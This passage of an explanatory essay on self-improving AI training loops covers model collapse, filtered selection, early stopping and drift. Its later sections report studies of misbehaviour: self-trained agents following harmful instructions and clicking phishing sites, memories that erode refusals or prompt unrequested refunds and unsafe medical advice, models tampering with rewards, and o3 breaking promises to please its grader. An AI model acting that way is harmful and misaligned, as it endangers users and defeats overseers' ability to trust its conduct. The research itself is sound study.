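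Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that this setup discards the old data every round, which developers don't need to do. When they added each generation's output to the original data instead, the error stayed bounded. The same is true of the bell curve example. If each new curve is fitted to all the numbers drawn so far, generation t multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(nt²), and about 98% of the original variance remains after 100 generations.

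### What a filter changes

In the bell-curve example, each new curve is fitted to every number drawn from the last one, while most agent loops keep or reward only the attempts that pass a check. Suppose each number measures the quality of an attempt, and a perfect filter keeps the better half. Fitting the next curve to that half raises its mean by 0.80 standard deviations. It also reduces the variance to 36% of its previous value in a single round, about the same loss as in 100 generations without a filter.

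The second round then has less variety to select from, so it raises the centre by only 0.48 of the original standard deviation. The third adds 0.29 and the fourth 0.17. The total rise never exceeds about two original standard deviations, even though the filter makes no mistakes. If the filter preferred the worse half, quality would fall just as fast.

Real loops have ways around this limit. The environment can return facts the model didn't have, and a proposer can write new kinds of task. Training also updates a pretrained model instead of fitting a new one, so the model doesn't immediately lose what it learned from data that are no longer available. But a filter can't preserve a useful action that the model rarely tries. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tests this with games in which a key usually works but a hammer is sometimes the better choice. When the agent saw enough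 successful switches to the hammer, reinforcement learning closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the base model and the best possible policy. When switches were rare, training cut the base model's small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half.

Gains also fade quickly in practice. Yu and colleagues repeatedly trained two mathematics models on answers the models had labelled themselves. By the third iteration, the smaller model's average score had risen from 37.1 to 40.3 and the larger model's from 45.3 to 50.6. Further iterations added little or lowered the scores. Yu and colleagues attribute this to errors that build up in the labels. The filtered bell curve suggests that gains would shrink even with perfect labels, though it can't explain why some scores fell.

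### R-Zero over 15 rounds

Wang and colleagues ran R-Zero, the loop that learns from majority votes, for 15 rounds instead of the usual few. They used a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and tested it on the same 500 mathematics problems at five points, with eight attempts per problem.

| Round | pass@1 | pass@8 | Distinct correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
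| 3 | 42.3% | 74.6% | 2.74 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

Accuracy peaked in round 4 and was 4.7 points lower by round 8, though Wang and colleagues say the decline began in round 9. The number of distinct solutions had already started to fall by round 4.

They attribute the decline to training on answers the model can already produce, which concentrates it on fewer solutions. That explains the loss of variety but doesn't fully explain the fall in pass@1, because a model that gives its most common answers more often should usually get better at single attempts. Wrong labels probably contributed, since the accuracy of R-Zero's labels had fallen round by round in the original experiments.

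To detect the problem early, the team defined a quantity called learnable information gain. After each round, they train a small language model, with 160 million parameters, on that round's questions and answers. This model then scores the text of the next round. A text's cost ℓ is the average of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability the small model gave each token, so unfamiliar text costs more. The gain in round t is:

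C = average ℓ of round t − average ℓ of round t − 1

Suppose that 80% of the previous round's questions were algebra and 20% were counting problems. For simplicity, let the small model predict only the type of question. Its loss is −log₂ 0.8 = 0.32 bits on an algebra question and −log₂ 0.2 = 2.32 bits on a counting problem, for an average of 0.72 bits. If the new round has equal numbers of each, the average loss is 1.32 bits, and the gain is 0.60 bits. If the mixture stays the same, the gain is zero.

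When the small model fits the previous round exactly, the gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence plus the change in entropy. The divergence measures how far the new distribution differs from the old one and is never negative. Entropy measures variety, and it can fall by enough to cancel the divergence. For example, if one round has four equally common types of question and the next has only two of them, each question still takes 2 bits to encode, so the gain is zero even though half the types have disappeared. The gain also doesn't measure whether the text is true. A round of random text would score a large gain because it is hard to predict.

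In the R-Zero run, the gain reached zero in round 3 and then fluctuated around zero. Four better-known signals, including the variance of the rewards and the entropy of the model's output, gave no clear warning. Yu and colleagues propose watching for a sustained fall in entropy on generated data. This result is a reason to test that proposal over many rounds before relying on it.

Wang and colleagues stop training once the gain has stayed below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds in a row. This rule would have stopped the R-Zero run at about its peak. They report the same rise, plateau and decline in other methods, including SPIN and Absolute Zero, where the gain fell below the threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. The rule requires no labelled problems. Across the methods they monitored, it raised average final accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%, within a percentage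 point of the result from choosing the best round in hindsight.

The rule saves the best model but doesn't let it improve further. The team's full method also gave more weight to unfamiliar questions and answers during training. The table shows its average score on seven mathematics tests.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Neither the stopping rule nor the weighting | 50.2 |
| Weighting only | 51.3 |
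| Stopping rule only | 52.5 |
| Both | 53.6 |
| Both, followed by training on outside problems | 55.7 |

The outside problems, which resembled ones the model was getting wrong, helped about as much as the stopping rule. This fits the idea that the loop had run short of new material before the model reached the limit of what it could learn.

### Collapse with a correct reward

A correct reward doesn't always prevent a decline either. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models, with three and seven billion parameters, on existing programming problems. A program ran each model's code and gave a reward of 1 if it worked and 0 otherwise. No model wrote the tasks or voted on the answers.

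The training method was REINFORCE, a simple form of reinforcement learning that makes each attempt more likely in proportion to its reward. In one run of 200 steps, the larger model's pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% in about 50 steps and then fell almost to zero. Individual readings were noisy, and the step-50 version scored 63% when Lin restarted training from it. The starting point still affected the outcome. After 20 more steps, the step-50 version reached 81%, while the version from step 150, already in decline, fell to zero.

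A common safeguard is a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, but it didn't help here. Lin ran three blocks of 50 steps, each starting from the end of the one before. Without a penalty, the blocks ended at 6%, 75% and 22%. With a fixed penalty, they ended at 7%, 10% and 8%. Lin attributes this to the penalty tying each new block to the damaged model left by the previous block.

The main experiment used ten consecutive blocks of 20 steps and compared three remedies:

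- Early stopping keeps the best version from each block and limits the next block to three steps more than it took to reach that peak.
- A controller called CARE compares each block's final accuracy with its peak. It then decides whether to continue, run a shorter trial or go back to an earlier version, and adjusts its threshold when its predictions fail.
- GRPO replaces REINFORCE as the training method.

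| Model | Training | Final accuracy | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | REINFORCE | 4.9% | 5 |
| | REINFORCE with early stopping | 8.2% | 5 |
| | REINFORCE with CARE | 9.5% | 5 |
| 7 billion parameters | REINFORCE | 11.8% | 5 |
| | REINFORCE with CARE | 13.8% | 5 |
| | REINFORCE with early stopping | 22.2% | 3 |
| | GRPO | 20.7% | 5 |
| | GRPO with CARE | 20.4% | 5 |
| | GRPO with early stopping | 17.0% | 3 |

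On the smaller model, CARE did better than plain REINFORCE in four of five paired runs. Early stopping and GRPO helped the larger model much more. GRPO didn't prevent the fall within a block, which was about 17 points with either method, but more of the improvement carried over into the next block. GRPO with early stopping did better than GRPO alone in two of three runs, but not in the third because of a sudden fall in the last block. The fall usually began around step 17 of 20, so a controller that acted only at the end of a block was too late.

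None of the remedies saved much of the improvement. The larger model had started the 200-step run at 25%, so if the tests are comparable, even the best remedy left it no better than before training.

Chen and colleagues, in their survey of self-improvement, attribute model collapse and loss of variety to weak verification. Lin's results are a counterexample, because the decline occurred even though the reward came from running the code. But not every loop with a correct reward collapses. DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved over 10,400 steps with GRPO on about 208,000 questions, whereas Lin's blocks had only 50 training problems each. A narrow set of tasks and an unstable training method are therefore more likely causes of the decline Lin found than anything common to all reinforcement learning.

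### Habits that the reward does not measure

Training can also damage skills that the loop never tests. All of a network's skills share the same parameters, so an update that improves one skill usually changes the others. A skill that earlier training had tuned carefully is more likely to get worse than better. If the loop doesn't measure that skill, no reward pushes the parameters back. Lin found that gains on the training problems didn't carry over to harder problems or to ones that were not in English. Lin also cites a 2024 paper by Wu and colleagues, in which repeated self-training raised pass@1 but reduced variety and performance on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

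A habit can also spread or disappear because it happens to accompany success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use for natural selection. In its simplest form, the change in how common a trait is equals:

covariance of reward and trait / average reward

The covariance is positive if attempts with the trait earn more than average and negative if they earn less.

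Suppose that an agent stops to check whether a command is dangerous in half of its attempts. Checking uses up steps, so only 40% of attempts with a check finish the task, compared with 60% of the others. Let the reward be 1 for finishing and 0 otherwise, with no term for checking. The average reward is 0.5, and the covariance between checking and reward is 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05. If training copies the successful attempts, the share with a check falls by 0.05/0.5, or 10 percentage points, to 40% in the first round. If the success rates stay the same, it falls to 12% after five rounds and under 2% after ten, although nobody chose to remove the habit.

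The paper tests the equation on a very small simulated policy trained with GRPO. The reward depended only on the quality of an action. A second trait had no effect on the reward, but it spread when the experimenters made it more common among good actions and declined when they made it more common among bad ones. These changes closely followed the equation. A trait that appeared in none of the available actions couldn't spread.

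### Safety after self-training

Absolute Zero's developers noticed one alarming sentence during training, which they called an "uh-oh moment". In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) systematically measured safety in several self-improving systems, including models trained with Absolute Zero. They looked for changes in the weights, stored memories and the tools that agents write or download.

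Every model the team tested that had trained on self-generated data gave fewer safe responses to harmful requests than before. The team also repeated Absolute Zero's training for 200 steps, tested safety every ten steps, and found a gradual decline. An agent that operates a computer changed more visibly. It had refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites, but after training on tasks matched to its own failures, it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites.

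Some of the decline in the Absolute Zero models' safety may have come from greater ability. A base model hasn't been trained to refuse requests, and it can seem safe because its answers to harmful questions are incoherent. Comparing models only before and after training also can't show whether self-written tasks weaken refusals more than ordinary tasks would.

The result for memory is harder to explain in this way, because the weights stayed fixed. A coding agent based on a Qwen3 model with 480 billion parameters worked on real software problems for three rounds and saved strategies from its past attempts. The team then asked it to write harmful code, with and without these strategies in its prompt:

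| Response to harmful requests | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Attack succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% |

The strategies came from ordinary programming, where an agent succeeds by completing the task and seldom needs to refuse one. Deleting the strategies should restore the agent's earlier behaviour, which is an advantage over changing the weights. In Agent Hospital too, the developers could in principle have removed the rules they suspected of causing the dip in cardiology.

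An agent can also learn the wrong measure of success from its memories. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and feedback. A service agent whose records linked refunds with good ratings began offering refunds nobody had requested. A medical agent told a patient who had been shot to take deep breaths, because reassurance had worked before. Several leading models acted against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases, though GPT-5 did so least often. The researchers designed these histories to mislead, so the figure indicates how easily a bad memory can influence an agent, not how often agents form one.

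In the experiments on tools, agents built on leading models wrote and reused tools with possible security flaws in over 76% of cases. They failed to recognise and reject malicious external tools nearly 93% of the time. These failures become more serious over repeated rounds because an agent that saves a flawed tool can reuse it in every later task.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a later paper, trained models in four kinds of game with a built-in flaw. In one, the models could tamper with the reward, and in another they evaluated themselves. The models often learned to exploit the flaw without being told to. This differs from drift because the faulty reward encouraged the behaviour.

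Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, removed the outside standard altogether. A two-billion-parameter model answered questions, mostly about itself, and gave each of its own answers a reward from 0 to 9. Zhong repeated the training 60 times with the same starting model and the same questions in the same order, but the runs ended differently. The untrained model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, while trained versions claimed to be anything from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China. Many also claimed to have feelings, although some of these had learned to answer yes to almost any question.

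Zhong calls this a toy project, but it illustrates the wandering centre of the bell curve well, because small random differences early in training grew and nothing outside the model corrected them.

### Models that side with their grader

A model can also change its reasons for behaving well while its behaviour in training stays the same. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This is normally hard to see, because if the grader rewards honesty and the developers also want it, a model will be honest whether it follows the grader or the developers.

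The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing the model's beliefs. They trained two copies of a model further on invented documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's stated the reverse. The team then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

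| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The two versions compared were unreleased and came from a training run without safety training. The late version sided with whatever it predicted the grader would favor much more than the earlier one did. The same trend appeared on average across 14 coding tests in which the conflict was over harmless matters, such as quotation mark style. When the conflict was between two authorities other than the grader, such as users and developers, the model's preferences changed comparatively little.

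The result may not apply to every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

One possible reason is that training has to be varied enough. *Physics of RL*, an essay with a mathematical toy model, divides attempts into those that reason about the reward and those that use a skill specific to one environment. Each approach improves with practice. If 100,000 training attempts are split evenly among ten environments, each environment-specific skill gets up to 10,000 attempts of practice, but with 1,000 environments it gets at most 100. Reasoning about the reward is useful in every environment, so practice in one can help in all the others.

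The essay's conclusion that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely depends on the assumptions that reasoning about the reward gives an advantage on average and carries over between environments at least as well as local skills do. The author also assumes that practising one approach doesn't improve the other, but considers this unrealistic.

Reward-seeking works in many environments, but a commenter on *Physics of RL* points out that arithmetic does too. Varied training should therefore also strengthen useful general skills, and the toy model alone doesn't determine whether those skills or reward-seeking will benefit more. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

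Højmark and colleagues' experiment and the Apollo framework both concern reinforcement learning in general, and neither shows that self-generated data makes a model more reward-seeking. A common remedy for loops that run short of new material is to add more kinds of task. If the essay's hypothesis is correct, this remedy may also make the model more reward-seeking when the same grader scores all the new tasks.

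### Why Go did not show this drift

AlphaGo Zero trained only on games from its last few iterations. When a bell curve is repeatedly refitted to its own samples, discarding the older data in this way causes the collapse. In Go, however, the rules determined the winner of every new game in every generation of self-play. If the network began to overrate a kind of position, the program would steer toward it and lose some of those games, and the results would lower the estimate again. This correction worked only for positions that came up in play, which is why KataGo could keep misjudging rings of stones.

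The program also had no other skills to lose, because it only played Go. Its style changed during training as it discovered standard corner sequences that people use, then dropped some of them for its own variations. This affected only its chance of winning, which the final score measured. A similar change in a language-model agent could mean that it no longer warns a patient or checks a dangerous command.

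Reward-seeking would have made no difference either. The rules were the grader, and a win under the rules was exactly what the designers wanted.
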